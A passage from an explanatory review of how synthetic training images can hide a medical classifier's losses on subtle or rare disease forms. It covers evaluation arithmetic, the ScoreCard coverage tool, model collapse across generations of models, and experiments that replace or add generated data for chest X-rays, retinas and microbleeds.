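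The difference between one and three images out of 12 could easily be chance. The readers also called four of ten real X-rays fake, so this kind of test can be noisy. In a larger test, as in the melanoma and tissue reviews, readers would still judge one image at a time and couldn't see what the set lacks.

Asking readers to look for signs of disease works better than asking them whether images look real. That is how the London graders noticed that "mild" retinas showed no retinopathy, and the ophthalmologists who graded DR-GAN's images found the same fault. Neither group could have found it by judging realism alone.

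### The arithmetic of silence

Most studies finish by testing the classifier on real patients, which is the most trustworthy of the usual checks. But a single overall figure can hide a large loss.

Suppose a hospital's test set has 50 patients with a disease, five of whom have a subtle form. A classifier trained on real images finds 40 of the 45 typical cases and has a 30% chance of finding each subtle one, so it finds 41.5 patients on average, an overall sensitivity of 83%. The hospital then adds synthetic images with few subtle cases to the training data, and the classifier's chance of finding each subtle case falls to 10%. It still finds 40 typical cases, so it misses only one more patient on average, and overall sensitivity falls to 81%.

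One more missed patient would probably go unnoticed. If a classifier finds 41 of 50 patients with the disease, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 69% to 90%. Retraining the same network with a different random starting point could easily change that count by one. If the test set also has 950 healthy patients, one more missed case lowers sensitivity by 2 percentage points but overall accuracy by only 0.1.

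Overall sensitivity may even improve. If the synthetic images help the classifier find two more typical cases, it finds 42.5 patients on average and its sensitivity rises from 83% to 85%. The hospital would report a gain, but among 1,000 future patients with the disease, 100 would have the subtle form, and the classifier would find 10 of them instead of the 30 the old one would have found.

AUROC averages in the same way:

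overall AUROC = 0.9 × AUROC for typical cases + 0.1 × AUROC for subtle cases

If the AUROC on subtle cases falls from 0.70 to 0.50, the overall AUROC drops by 0.02, and an improvement of 0.025 on typical cases would more than offset that. Similarly, the pneumothorax classifier's overall AUROC did not reveal its weakness on patients without a chest drain, even though no synthetic data was involved.

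### Validation on synthetic data

A hospital with very few real cases might also test its classifier on generated images. The test set would then contain each subtype in the proportion the generator produces it. Suppose 10% of patients have a subtle form of the disease, and the classifier finds 90% of typical cases and 30% of subtle ones. Its true sensitivity is 84%, but if only 2% of the generated cases are subtle, the synthetic test gives 88.8%. If the classifier then gets worse and finds only 10% of subtle cases, its true sensitivity falls to 82%, while the synthetic test gives 88.4%. If the generator never produces the subtle form, the synthetic test gives 90% both times. The subtle form would be missing from both the synthetic training data and the test set, so the test couldn't reveal the omission.

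Earlier experiments show how large the errors can be. At the lung-nodule detector's strict setting, testing on generated scans would have more than doubled its apparent sensitivity to the smallest nodules. In Kua and Song's study, classifiers' error rates on real and generated skin-lesion images differed by up to 40 percentage points. False reassurance also appeared when He and colleagues trained models repeatedly on generated images.

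Even so, interest in synthetic test patients is growing. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is exploring them as a way to shorten trials of imaging devices from years to months. The article also describes a new statistical tool, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that uses topology, the mathematics of shape and connection, to measure how closely synthetic images match real ones. Its developers tried it on mammograms, tracking how breast cancer responds to different radiation doses. Yulia Gel, a statistician who helped develop the tool, says that trials with synthetic data should "reach the same conclusions we would get with real people." For a diagnostic device, those conclusions include how many faint cancers it misses, but the article gives no results for faint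 or unusual cancers.

### The FDA researchers' scorecard

*Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) presents ScoreCard, a broader check built by FDA researchers. This free software compares a synthetic dataset with a set of real patients' images, following seven criteria that Zamzmi and colleagues had proposed.

| Criterion | What it covers | How ScoreCard assesses it |
|---|---|---|
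| Congruence | Whether synthetic and real features have similar distributions | Distances and similarity scores |
| Coverage | Whether the synthetic data span the variety of the real data | Spread and range of the features |
| Constraint | Whether images obey known anatomical or geometric rules | Constraint violation rate |
| Completeness | Whether the dataset has the information its use requires | Share of expected fields present and values missing |
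| Consistency | Whether completeness is stable across patient groups or over time | Variance and differences between groups |
| Comprehension | Whether the documentation explains how the data were made | Checklist, without a number |
| Compliance | Whether the dataset follows regulations and policies | Left to the dataset's provider |

ScoreCard gives each criterion its own score, so a good result on one can't cancel a bad result on another.

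To measure coverage, the software can calculate the features' variance, entropy, distance from the centre of the data and the volume of their convex hull. In two dimensions, a convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Kahaki and colleagues reduced each image to a point in two dimensions, drew one hull around the real images and another around the synthetic ones, and divided the area the hulls shared by the total area they covered. A result of 1 means the hulls match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap.

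The constraint violation rate is the share of synthetic images that break at least one rule:

CVR = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ)

N is the number of synthetic images, and I(sᵢ, cₖ) is 1 if image sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 otherwise. The maximum over the rules is 1 if the image breaks any of them, so an image that breaks three rules is counted once. If 8 of 160 images break a rule, the rate is 5%. A rule might limit the shape of a cell or the size of a lesion. The software can also set limits from the range of values in the real images.

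This rate detects impossible images but not missing ones, so a generator that drew only ordinary retinas would have a rate of zero. If the limits come from a small set of real images, a rare form that none of those patients had may count as a violation. A developer who deleted every violation would then remove that form from the data.

### What the scorecard found

Kahaki and colleagues tested the software on three kinds of image, including pathology, for which the real set was 16 tissue images containing about 10,000 cell nuclei. Hull overlap was 0.23 for a roughly trained diffusion model and 0.65 for a fine-tuned one. In the full scorecard for a set of 160 synthetic images, the violation rate for individual features was about 1–5%, mostly because of brightness and colour. About 44% of the accompanying information was missing, compared with 12% for the real images. FID would not have revealed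 that gap, since it is calculated only from the images.

For mammography, Kahaki and colleagues compared 5,000 images from each of two generators with 3,775 images from American patients. The overlap was 0.41 for a GAN trained on Vietnamese mammograms and 0.76 for a diffusion model trained on Swedish ones. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the GAN lost anything it was trained on, and they suggest regional differences in the training data as a possible cause. Comparing each generator with its own training images would help to distinguish such differences from a loss of features.

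A simulator made the head CT images from a detailed digital model of a head, 1,000 with contrast dye and 1,000 without. Its designers had varied the ring of arteries at the base of the brain to match the variations in real people. Both sets had low coverage, and their points formed a tight cluster inside the much wider spread of the 1,800 real scans. But the software calculated the scores from average brightness, and the real scans, all made with dye, came from several makes of scanner run at different voltages, which changes brightness. The result is therefore little help in judging whether the simulator reproduced unusual arteries or aneurysms.

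The paper sets no universal pass mark because the meaning of a score depends on the type of scan, the chosen features and the intended use. The team is still studying how the scores relate to classifier performance, and it used only one real dataset for each type of image. None of the three demonstrations tested whether the software would detect a missing lesion.

### Why coverage can miss a tiny lesion

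Coverage is computed from image features, and the usual features describe the whole image. The network behind FID takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a 10-pixel microaneurysm in a 512-pixel retinal photograph shrinks to about six pixels wide. The network's last layers average each feature over an 8 by 8 grid, so a lesion that changes a feature in only one cell changes the average by a sixty-fourth as much. Differences in colour, lighting and vessel layout affect many cells at once, so they change the average much more.

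Suppose that, in the sphere method of measuring coverage, the sphere around one real diseased retina has a radius of 10, and erasing its microaneurysm would move the image by 0.5. A generated copy of this eye without the lesion would fall well inside the sphere and count as covering it. If the same happened for all 50 of the clinic's diseased retinas, coverage would be 100% even though no generated image contained a microaneurysm.

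Hulls can miss losses for two other reasons. ScoreCard draws them in the two directions in which the images vary most, and a few dots are unlikely to affect either. A hull also traces only the outer edge of the data, so the overlap doesn't change when a form of disease disappears from the middle. Hulls are better at detecting the loss of conspicuous oddities, which tend to lie at the edge.

ScoreCard accepts other features, so a developer could work around this by giving it the number of microaneurysms in each eye. If real eyes had zero to 12 and generated eyes had only zero or one, the coverage score would show the loss.

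### Checks that would reveal the loss

The most direct check is to measure sensitivity separately for each form of the disease, on real patients. A specialist has to sort the cases into subtypes first, but only in the test set, which is usually much smaller than the training set. Each figure also needs a confidence interval. If the classifier finds one of five subtle cases, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 62%, which includes both the 30% and the 10% in the earlier example. The hospital would need at least dozens of subtle cases to tell 30% from 10%. With only five, it should report that the classifier's sensitivity for this form is unknown.

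In lesion-level review, before any training, specialists mark the lesions in a shuffled mixture of real and generated images with the same disease label, and the developer compares the counts. A detector trained on real scans can count lesions in far more images, as in the nodule experiment. He and colleagues similarly ran a classifier trained on real X-rays on each generation of images and counted how many it flagged for 11 chest findings. However, counts for such broad labels can't reveal a missing subtype.

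A developer who specified where the generator should put lesions can also compare small crops around those places. A microaneurysm that covers 0.03% of a whole photograph covers about 2% of a 64-by-64-pixel crop.

Every result also needs a real-only baseline, which is a classifier with the same design and number of training steps, trained without synthetic images. The baseline should use classical augmentation, which matched or beat the generators in several of these experiments. A sensitivity of 81% is not an improvement if the baseline reached 83%. Training both classifiers several times shows how much of the difference is chance.

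The baseline is useful even when the test set is small, because the hospital can list the patients whose results changed. Suppose the new classifier finds three patients whom the baseline missed, and misses one whom the baseline found. Overall sensitivity has risen by four points, but a radiologist who looks at the four scans may see that the newly missed patient is one of the few with faint signs. One patient proves nothing, but it gives the hospital a reason to collect more similar cases before using the classifier.

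## Experiments that replace real data with generated data

When generated images replace all the real ones in a training set, a classifier can learn a sign of disease only if it appears in the generated images. Researchers have tested replacement in a single round, where a classifier trains on one generator's images, and in repeated rounds, where each new generator trains on the output of the previous one.

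### One round on chest X-rays

He and colleagues trained classifiers on either 5,000 real or 5,000 synthetic chest X-rays and tested them on the same 500 real X-rays. The classifiers trained on synthetic images did worse on most findings, with an AUROC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for both pleural effusion and fractures. The team estimates that losses of this size reduce sensitivity by about 5–10% at the same specificity.

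The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these losses, and the evidence is much better for effusion than for fractures. A pretrained classifier flagged effusion in 58% of the real X-rays. If about 290 of the 500 test images show one, chance would usually move the AUROC by no more than about 0.03, so a loss of 0.08 is probably real. Fractures appear on only about 2% of X-rays in the larger collection that these came from, which would leave around ten in the test set. With ten cases, an AUROC can easily be off by more than 0.1.

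The cause of the losses is also unclear. The generator took no labels or prompts, so its images came without diagnoses, and the paper does not explain how the team labelled them. If another classifier supplied the labels, its mistakes went into the training set. The generator also worked at 128 by 128 pixels, so each pixel covers roughly three millimetres of the chest and a 10-millimetre nodule is about three pixels wide.

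The team also compared training a classifier on 1,000 real X-rays with training it on the same 1,000 plus 4,000 synthetic ones. With the synthetic images, the classifier was slightly better at detecting some findings and worse at others, with no clear pattern, and the team again reported no intervals. This is a little surprising because the generator had trained on 5,534 real X-rays, so its output could have carried information about patients the classifier never saw, as happened in the lung-nodule experiment.

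### A general-purpose image model

Another study is more favourable to replacement. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose Google model that generates and edits images. They prompted it in ordinary English for chest X-rays, kidney CT scans and retinal photographs. For each task, they generated 300 images, half of them showing disease, then trained a classifier on 220 of them and tested it on real images.

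For the X-rays and CT scans, the comparison was a second classifier trained on a similar number of real images. For the retinal photographs, it was VisionFM, a large model pretrained on eye images, which was then fine-tuned on real photographs. The table shows the AUROCs with their 95% intervals.

| Task | Real test images | Trained on synthetic images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
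| Pneumonia, collection that includes children | 5,856 | 0.792 (0.747–0.837) | 0.845 (0.812–0.877) |
| Pneumonia, RSNA collection | 14,863 | 0.877 (0.843–0.910) | 0.908 (0.891–0.925) |
| Kidney stones | 4,122 | 0.711 (0.600–0.823) | 0.749 (0.602–0.897) |
| Retinal detachment, public collection | 1,149 | 0.963 (0.948–0.975) | 0.937 (0.905–0.969) |
| Retinal detachment, private collection | 141 | 0.663 (0.627–0.698) | 0.628 (0.558–0.700) |

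The classifiers trained on synthetic images clearly learned something about real disease. On pneumonia and kidney stones, the classifiers trained on real images scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of classifier perform equally well, because the intervals are wide and the team did not design the study to show that synthetic images are as good as real ones. The real-image classifiers were also easy to match, because so few real images can show only a few of the forms a disease takes.

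Most of the signs in these tests are not subtle. In a retinal detachment, part of the retina has pulled away from the back of the eye, which often changes a large part of the photograph. The RSNA pneumonia test excluded X-rays that were abnormal but showed no lung opacity, so the classifier only had to separate opaque lungs from normal ones. Kidney stones are small, but they usually show up bright white on CT. Nano Banana drew them less well than any other sign. An expert rated the plausibility of the CT images from 1 to 5. Those with stones averaged 3.40, partly because the stones looked too round, while normal ones averaged 4.92.

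Peng and colleagues do not report sensitivity for faint cases separately, but they published heat maps of the image regions that influenced the retinal classifier's output. The maps centred on the detachment when it was obvious, but when it was faint they centred on the blood vessels and optic disc, as they did in healthy eyes. These are only example images, but they suggest that the classifier had not learned what a faint detachment looks like.

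The steep drop on the private retinal collection may have occurred because Nano Banana saw the public test photographs during its own training, which would make the 0.963 too favourable. But VisionFM's score fell slightly further, so the private photographs may be harder. They include only 30 detached retinas, so either AUROC could be off by about 0.1.

These problems did not show up in tests on generated images. On synthetic images held back from training, the pneumonia classifier had an AUROC of 0.994 and the retinal classifier had 0.995. Flaws in the generated X-rays also affected performance a great deal. They carried a digital watermark and showed too much of the body below the chest. Before the team cropped them, the AUROC on the collection that includes children was only 0.643.

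Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, varied from task to task. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the disease. Doubling every patient's estimated risk would keep the patients in the same order and leave AUROC unchanged, but a clinic that referred everyone above 20% would then refer people whose true risk was just over 10%. The synthetic-trained classifiers were better calibrated than the real-trained ones on kidney stones and on the X-ray collection that includes children. They were worse on the RSNA X-rays, and in the additional tests they generally overestimated risk. The training set's make-up may explain some of this, since half of the generated retinas had a detachment, compared with 11% in the public test collection.

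Peng and colleagues also used ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck to predict a person's age group, and replaced 240 of the 7,132 real images with synthetic ones. The AUROC was 0.719 before the swap and 0.729 after, so the swap did no visible harm, but it affected only 3% of the training set. In another test, they generated ultrasound images meant to show people with different body mass indexes. An expert found the images plausible but picked the heavier person correctly in only 18 of 50 pairs, picked wrongly in 16 and could not tell in the other 16.

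### Larger synthetic sets and partial replacement

The best result for replacement comes from a much larger experiment. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained RoentGen-v2, a successor to the model that generates chest X-rays from text descriptions, on 68,000 real X-rays with their reports. They then used it to generate 565,154 synthetic X-rays, balanced by sex and ethnicity.

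A classifier trained only on the synthetic X-rays had an average AUROC of 0.756 on patients from the original hospital, slightly below the 0.772 of a classifier trained on 66,000 real X-rays. On X-rays from other institutions, the synthetic-only classifier usually did as well or better, scoring 0.753 against 0.721 on PadChest, 0.715 against 0.700 on CheXpert, and 0.635 against 0.641 on VinDr, where the difference was not significant. One passage in the paper gives the real-only CheXpert figure as 0.661, but that number belongs to a different collection. Matching the real data on outside X-rays required at least 300,000 synthetic images, about five for every real one.

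This is strong evidence that replacement can work for broad labels. Moroianu and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, a model pretrained on everyday pictures, and took their prompts from real radiology reports, so the requested findings matched those of real patients. The generator trained by He and colleagues had neither advantage and was trained on about a twelfth as many X-rays. But an average AUROC over many findings is a poor measure of performance on the rare ones. There was also some loss in the images that Moroianu and colleagues generated. A classifier trained on real X-rays had an AUROC of 0.81 at identifying the requested findings in generated images, compared with 0.88 for the labelled findings in real ones. Their automatic filter would not have removed images that lacked the requested findings, because it checked only sex, age and ethnicity.

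In a smaller experiment, reported in *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained six networks to recognise 103 rare genetic conditions from photographs of children's faces. At the best size of synthetic training set, three networks did better than with real photographs and three did worse. The best network trained on real photographs was right 15.9% of the time and the best trained on synthetic ones 13.3%, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

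The percentages are consistent with a test set of 113 photographs, so that gap is about three children. The comparison also favors the synthetic data, because it uses each network's best result from five training-set sizes. Feng and colleagues ranked the generated faces by how closely they resembled the typical real face for each condition and added them to the training set in that order. Accuracy usually peaked at about 8,000 images, then fell sharply when they added the 2,000 or so lowest-ranked ones. The experiment can't show whether those faces were faulty or unusual but correct.

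*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) tested classifiers that grade images of early embryos, replacing a growing share of their real training images with synthetic ones. Once the synthetic share passed 60%, accuracy fell significantly for every classifier and generator setting. Smaller losses may have begun at lower shares without reaching statistical significance, and overall accuracy would not show whether accuracy on unusual embryos fell first.

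### Model collapse

If a developer trains a new generator on an earlier generator's output, the errors of both can add up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made this problem widely known as model collapse. The paper describes an early stage, in which a model loses the rare cases in its original data, and a late stage, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles that data.

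Rare cases can disappear even if every generator is perfect. Suppose each one learns the proportions in its training set exactly and then produces M new examples. If a finding makes up a share q of the training set, the chance that none of the new examples shows it is

(1 − q)^M

If one of 1,000 X-rays shows a rare fracture, the chance of losing the fracture in the first round is 37%. Once it is lost, no later generator can bring it back, and the chance of losing it rises to about 69% after four rounds. A finding that starts with ten cases has only about a 2% chance of being lost over the same four rounds. Real generators also introduce errors from the network's limited capacity and from the way it trains.

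Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on generated text. By the ninth generation of the model, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

That last result led other researchers to question how much the alarming version of the experiment proves. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with accumulating them, which means keeping the real data and all earlier synthetic data. For a simple linear model, Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that the error after n rounds of replacement grows in proportion to n. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that with accumulation it stays within a limit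 proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments on language models, molecules and photographs of faces broadly agreed. They also tried training sets that grew just as fast but contained only synthetic data, and the language models still got worse.

The face experiment is the most relevant to medicine. When generated images replaced the real ones, the generator eventually produced a single face. When generated images accumulated alongside the real ones, its faces still varied in major ways, such as between men and women, but they no longer had glasses or accessories. The average error stayed fairly low even though these less common features disappeared.

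Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. In one experiment, the FID of generated faces doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because quality had fallen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because quality had stopped falling. Schaeffer and colleagues consider total replacement "highly unrealistic" for models trained on the internet, since developers don't delete the old data, but they still expect some rare data to disappear. They note that the proofs of stability concern average error, and that researchers have not yet linked the loss of rare cases to whether developers replace or accumulate data.

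### Four generations of medical models

He and colleagues ran the replacement experiment on medical data. They trained a first model on real data, used its output to train a second, and continued until four models in a row had learned only from their predecessors' output. They started each text model from the same pretrained network, so only the training data changed between rounds. Otherwise, a model might have got worse simply from repeated training.

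The experiment on written reports started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 216,307 chest X-ray reports. The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. In a sample of the fourth generation's reports, masses, nodules and fractures did not appear, while pneumonia, effusion and enlarged hearts still did. This is the clearest loss of less common findings in the paper.

The team's text-generation settings probably sped up the decline because they favoured likely words over unlikely ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that their language models also got worse faster with more conservative sampling.

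The results were different for Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, on 1,000 records of people with glaucoma. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant to eye care, and the terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A simple diversity check would count the larger vocabulary as an improvement.

In another test, two physicians edited hospital discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which model had written them. They changed 56.8% of the text from a model trained on real summaries and 87.6% of the text from the last two generations.

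**Reports from real X-rays.** A second experiment used a model that writes reports from X-rays. The team gave every generation the same 9,781 real X-rays and replaced only the reports with generated ones. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at first to 0.9% by the fourth generation. Average sensitivity for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%. The false reassurance rate, which measures how often the model reported "no acute findings" when a critical finding was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

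If the first model overlooks a faint effusion, the second model trains on a real X-ray that shows the effusion and a report that doesn't mention it. The second model learns to treat such X-rays as normal and is then likely to overlook slightly clearer effusions as well. The first model found 83% of effusions. If each later model had kept 83% of what its predecessor found, the fourth generation would still have found about 39%. In fact it found almost none, so the errors grew from round to round.

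Some of the paper's figures for this experiment contradict one another:

- Detection of pneumothorax falls from 82% to 30% in one passage and rises from 34.2% to 95.2% in another.
- The share of X-rays that the first model called normal is 60% in one place and 40.1% in another, though both accounts end at about 95%.
- The text gives a 70% fall in a combined safety score, but the scores themselves, 0.843 and 0.381, amount to a 55% fall.

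The 30% figure for pneumothorax fits the average sensitivity of 8% better than the 95.2% figure, which may result from the counting method. The team searched for the name of each finding and checked the 30 characters before it for a negation. In a routine sentence such as "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "No" is more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so the search could count a normal report as a diagnosis of collapsed lung. That would explain how 95% of the reports could seem normal while 95% also seemed to mention pneumothorax.

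The reports became nearly identical, four of the five findings almost disappeared from them, and false reassurance rose. These results hold up, but the exact level of false reassurance is less certain. If 95% of reports described a normal chest, one would expect more than 40% of the patients with critical findings to receive a reassuring report, unless the team counted only certain phrases or divided by all reports.

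**Images.** The third experiment used the same kind of small X-ray generator as the one-round test, with 5,534 images in each generation. The FID rose from 22.9 for the first set of synthetic images to 115.9 for the fourth. Another passage gives 28.7 and 98.2, so the FID worsened three- to fivefold.

The team used a classifier trained on real X-rays to count findings in the generated images. The three most common findings (enlarged hearts, collapsed areas of lung and effusions) stayed fairly stable, but consolidation and pneumonia declined markedly and lung opacity became increasingly rare. Effusions were therefore lost from the reports but not from the images. Some of the missing findings may still have been present but looked too strange for the classifier to recognise.

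The share of men also rose from 53% to 70%, and the patients' ages narrowed towards about 60. Men and people of about 60 were already common in the original data, so the generator was exaggerating existing patterns.

### The remedies that He and colleagues tested

To limit the damage, the team tried mixing real data into every round, generating more synthetic data, and filtering. For written reports, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (1 is perfect). Perplexity on real reports was about 5.4 for the model trained on real data and 211.5 after four rounds of purely synthetic training. Including real reports in every round prevented most of this increase. Perplexity was 8.2 with 25% real reports and 6.2 with 75%.

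Other measures improved less. With 25% real data, the generated reports used 43 different words, fewer than the 62 with no real data. In the X-ray experiment, the age distribution was off by 10.3 years without real images, 10.5 years with 25% and 7.6 years with 75%. With 50% real images, the share of men was 52.6%, the closest to its original level.

Generating more synthetic data did not solve the problem. In the fourth generation, using five times as many X-rays improved the FID only from 192 to 172, and 74% of the patients were men with or without the extra images. (These FIDs are higher than the earlier ones, probably because this test began with only 500 images.) In the written reports, perplexity was worse with the extra data, at 346.6, but the standard deviation of the smaller set's score was 209, so the difference could be due to chance. If rare findings had disappeared only because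 each sample was too small, a fivefold increase should have helped much more. The result suggests that most of the damage came from errors in the generators, which larger samples repeat.

Filtering worked better. For the text, the team kept the synthetic reports closest to the real ones and favored the most unusual real reports. With 25% real data, this raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93. For the images, they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the synthetic X-rays, which improved the FID by 40%, to nearly the level that unfiltered mixing reached with 50% real data. Favoring unusual real reports is a sensible way to protect rare findings, but the results for the remedies mostly cover general quality, age and sex, and do not show whether masses, nodules and fractures came back.

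### How often developers replace everything

Hospitals are unlikely to replace all their real data over several rounds. The eye clinic would not delete its 50 images of diseased retinas after generating new ones, and a hospital's archive gains real patients every day. He and colleagues acknowledge that they studied an accelerated version of the problem and real contamination may be more gradual. Their four-generation results are best read as showing which information disappears first when no real data is added, not as predicting how fast medical AI will get worse.

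A single round of replacement is more realistic than repeated rounds, because a hospital might share only synthetic images with a partner to protect privacy. A second round could follow if the partner trained its own generator on those images. The partner would have no real patient images to keep in its training set, so the reassuring results from experiments that accumulate real and synthetic data would not apply.

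Medical records come closer to a continuing loop. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI connected to their record systems in 2024. If software drafts a report and a doctor signs it unchanged, a later model may learn from it as though a person had written it. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a 2026 viewpoint article, presents this as a theoretical risk, not an observed one. Of the three experiments by He and colleagues, the one that used real X-rays and machine-written reports is closest to this situation, although doctors in a working hospital would correct some of the reports.

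*Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord*, a 2026 study, describes an experiment with real MRI scans and machine-made labels. A model outlined the spinal cord on new scans, and a person normally corrected the failures before the next round of training. Without this correction, the retrained model underestimated the cord's cross-sectional area in healthy people, and its measurements varied more between types of scan. The scans were all real, so the errors came from the labels alone. Such errors could affect a diagnosis because a cord that looks too thin can be a sign of disease.

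## Experiments that add generated data to real data

A classifier trained on both real and synthetic images can still learn signs of disease that the generator dropped, because those signs remain in the real images. Many experiments show that adding synthetic images raises a classifier's overall scores, but few measure the effect on rare or subtle forms of a disease.

### The best results, on chest X-rays

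Dutt and colleagues ran the broadest test. They trained a classifier on 20,000 real chest X-rays, then retrained it eleven times, each time adding 20,000 synthetic X-rays from a different generator. They tested every version on the same 5,034 real X-rays. With real images alone, the average AUROC over 14 labels was 0.73. Eight of the generators raised it to 0.75 or 0.76, and three left it at 0.73.

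The gains were largest for some of the less common labels. The second column of the table gives the number of X-rays with each label in the generators' training data.

| Label | X-rays | AUROC, real only | AUROC with synthetic images added | Generators that raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 78,939 | 0.84 | 0.82–0.85 | 7 of 11 |
| Pneumothorax | 10,971 | 0.71 | 0.68–0.78 | 9 of 11 |
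| Lung lesion | 6,491 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.73 | 11 of 11 |
| Fracture | 4,671 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.63 | 9 of 11 |
| Pleural Other | 2,024 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.78 | 3 of 11 |

The gain on lung lesions is probably real. If lesions are as common in the test set as in the training data, about 140 test X-rays show one, and chance would usually move the AUROC by no more than about 0.05. But all eleven comparisons share one real-only result, and if that run was poor, every generator would look useful. "Pleural Other" probably has only about 43 test cases, so chance could move its AUROC by up to about 0.09 in either direction. The whole range from 0.65 to 0.78 is consistent with synthetic images making no difference to that label.

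Nine of the generators trained on 237,388 real X-rays, while the classifier saw 20,000. The synthetic images may therefore have helped by passing on what a generator had learned from X-rays that the classifier never saw. The results fit this explanation. In the three generators that did not help, the team had adjusted only a small added set of weights, which limits how much a model can learn. The six that it trained in full all helped, as did the two that could already generate X-rays. One of the six, Stable Diffusion 2, had the worst FID of all and covered only 6% of the real images' variety, yet it raised the average AUROC by 0.02.

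A hospital that holds all 237,388 X-rays could train its classifier on them directly. In the lung-nodule experiment with NodMAISI, synthetic scans no longer helped once the classifier was trained on all the real scans. The chest X-ray result is most relevant to a hospital that can obtain a generator but not the images it was trained on.

Poor generated images worsened results on tasks that depend on fine detail. Dutt and colleagues trained a network to outline the collarbones and scored the overlap with reference outlines, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.669 with 3,000 real X-rays, 0.671 after adding 3,000 images from one of the best generators, and 0.537 after adding the same number from Stable Diffusion 2. Report-writing software also got worse with images from an older generator and better with images from the newer ones. Dutt and colleagues suggest that a classifier relies mostly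 on broad shapes, which every generator preserved, while outlining and report-writing need the fine texture that weaker generators smooth away. If so, gains in average AUROC are weak evidence about diseases whose signs are fine texture.

In the same experiments, a classifier trained only on Stable Diffusion 2's images scored 0.50 on the rare label "Pleural Other", no better than guessing. Adding the real X-rays raised the score to 0.70, still below the 0.74 from real X-rays alone.

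### Fifty real images of a rare finding

The eye clinic's position is closer to the one studied in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026). Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues adapted FLUX.2, a large pretrained image generator, using about 50 chest X-rays that showed one rare finding, and generated about 1,000 more. They then trained a classifier with 0.5 to 20 synthetic images for every real diseased one and tested it on real X-rays.

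Adding four synthetic images per real one raised sensitivity from 13% to 74% and the F1 score from 0.19 to 0.69. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. These are the largest gains in this literature, and they come from a case that synthetic data are meant to solve.

However, the area under the precision-recall curve, reported in the same table, fell from 0.85 without synthetic images to 0.68 with four per real image. This measure summarises precision at every possible cutoff, so it depends only on how well the classifier ranks patients, not on the developer's choice of cutoff. The classifier trained only on real images was therefore already ranking most diseased patients near the top, but giving them scores below the cutoff. A lower cutoff would have found many of them without synthetic images. Adding synthetic images seems to have raised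 the scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the cutoff, but also made the ranking worse.

The method did improve ranking in the team's other test, on cracks in magnetic tiles, where the same measure rose from 0.14 to 0.31. So the X-ray result is weak evidence of better diagnosis. The comparison also did not include classical augmentation.

### Microbleeds, which a developer can draw

Cerebral microbleeds are old leaks from the brain's small blood vessels. Iron left by the blood disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so each microbleed appears as a dark dot on some types of MRI scan. They are a subtle feature because most are a few millimetres wide, and a blood vessel seen end-on or a speck of calcium can look almost identical.

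Because the physics is known, a developer can draw a microbleed directly into a real scan. No neural network has to learn it from a few examples, so the losses from compression, averaging and guidance do not arise. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CenSynCMB*, start with a small iron source and calculate the disturbance around it by multiplying the source's spatial frequencies by

D(k) = 1/3 − k_z² / |k|²

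where k is the spatial frequency and k_z is its component along the scanner's main field. From the disturbance they work out how much signal each voxel loses.

Hsu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation*, used a simpler method. They measured the size, shape and darkness of real microbleeds, drew ellipsoids with similar properties and blended five into each of 75 scans from people without microbleeds. They then trained a detector on real scans, with or without the synthetic ones, and tested it on 52 further scans containing 171 real microbleeds. The smallest size group in the table covers lesions below 15 cubic millimetres, or roughly 3 millimetres across.

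| Training scans | Microbleeds found | False alarms per scan | Smallest microbleeds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real | 82% | 1.27 | 56% |
| 40 real + 40 synthetic | 83% | 1.60 | 59% |
| 78 real | 85% | 1.14 | 68% |
| 78 real + 75 synthetic | 88% | 1.79 | 68% |

With synthetic scans added to all 78 real ones, the detector found 150 microbleeds instead of 146 and raised 93 false alarms instead of 59. It found no more of the smallest lesions. Increasing the number of real scans from 40 to 78 improved every measure, but adding 40 synthetic scans did not. The intervals overlap widely, so none of these differences is certain, but nothing here suggests that the synthetic lesions helped with the faintest cases.

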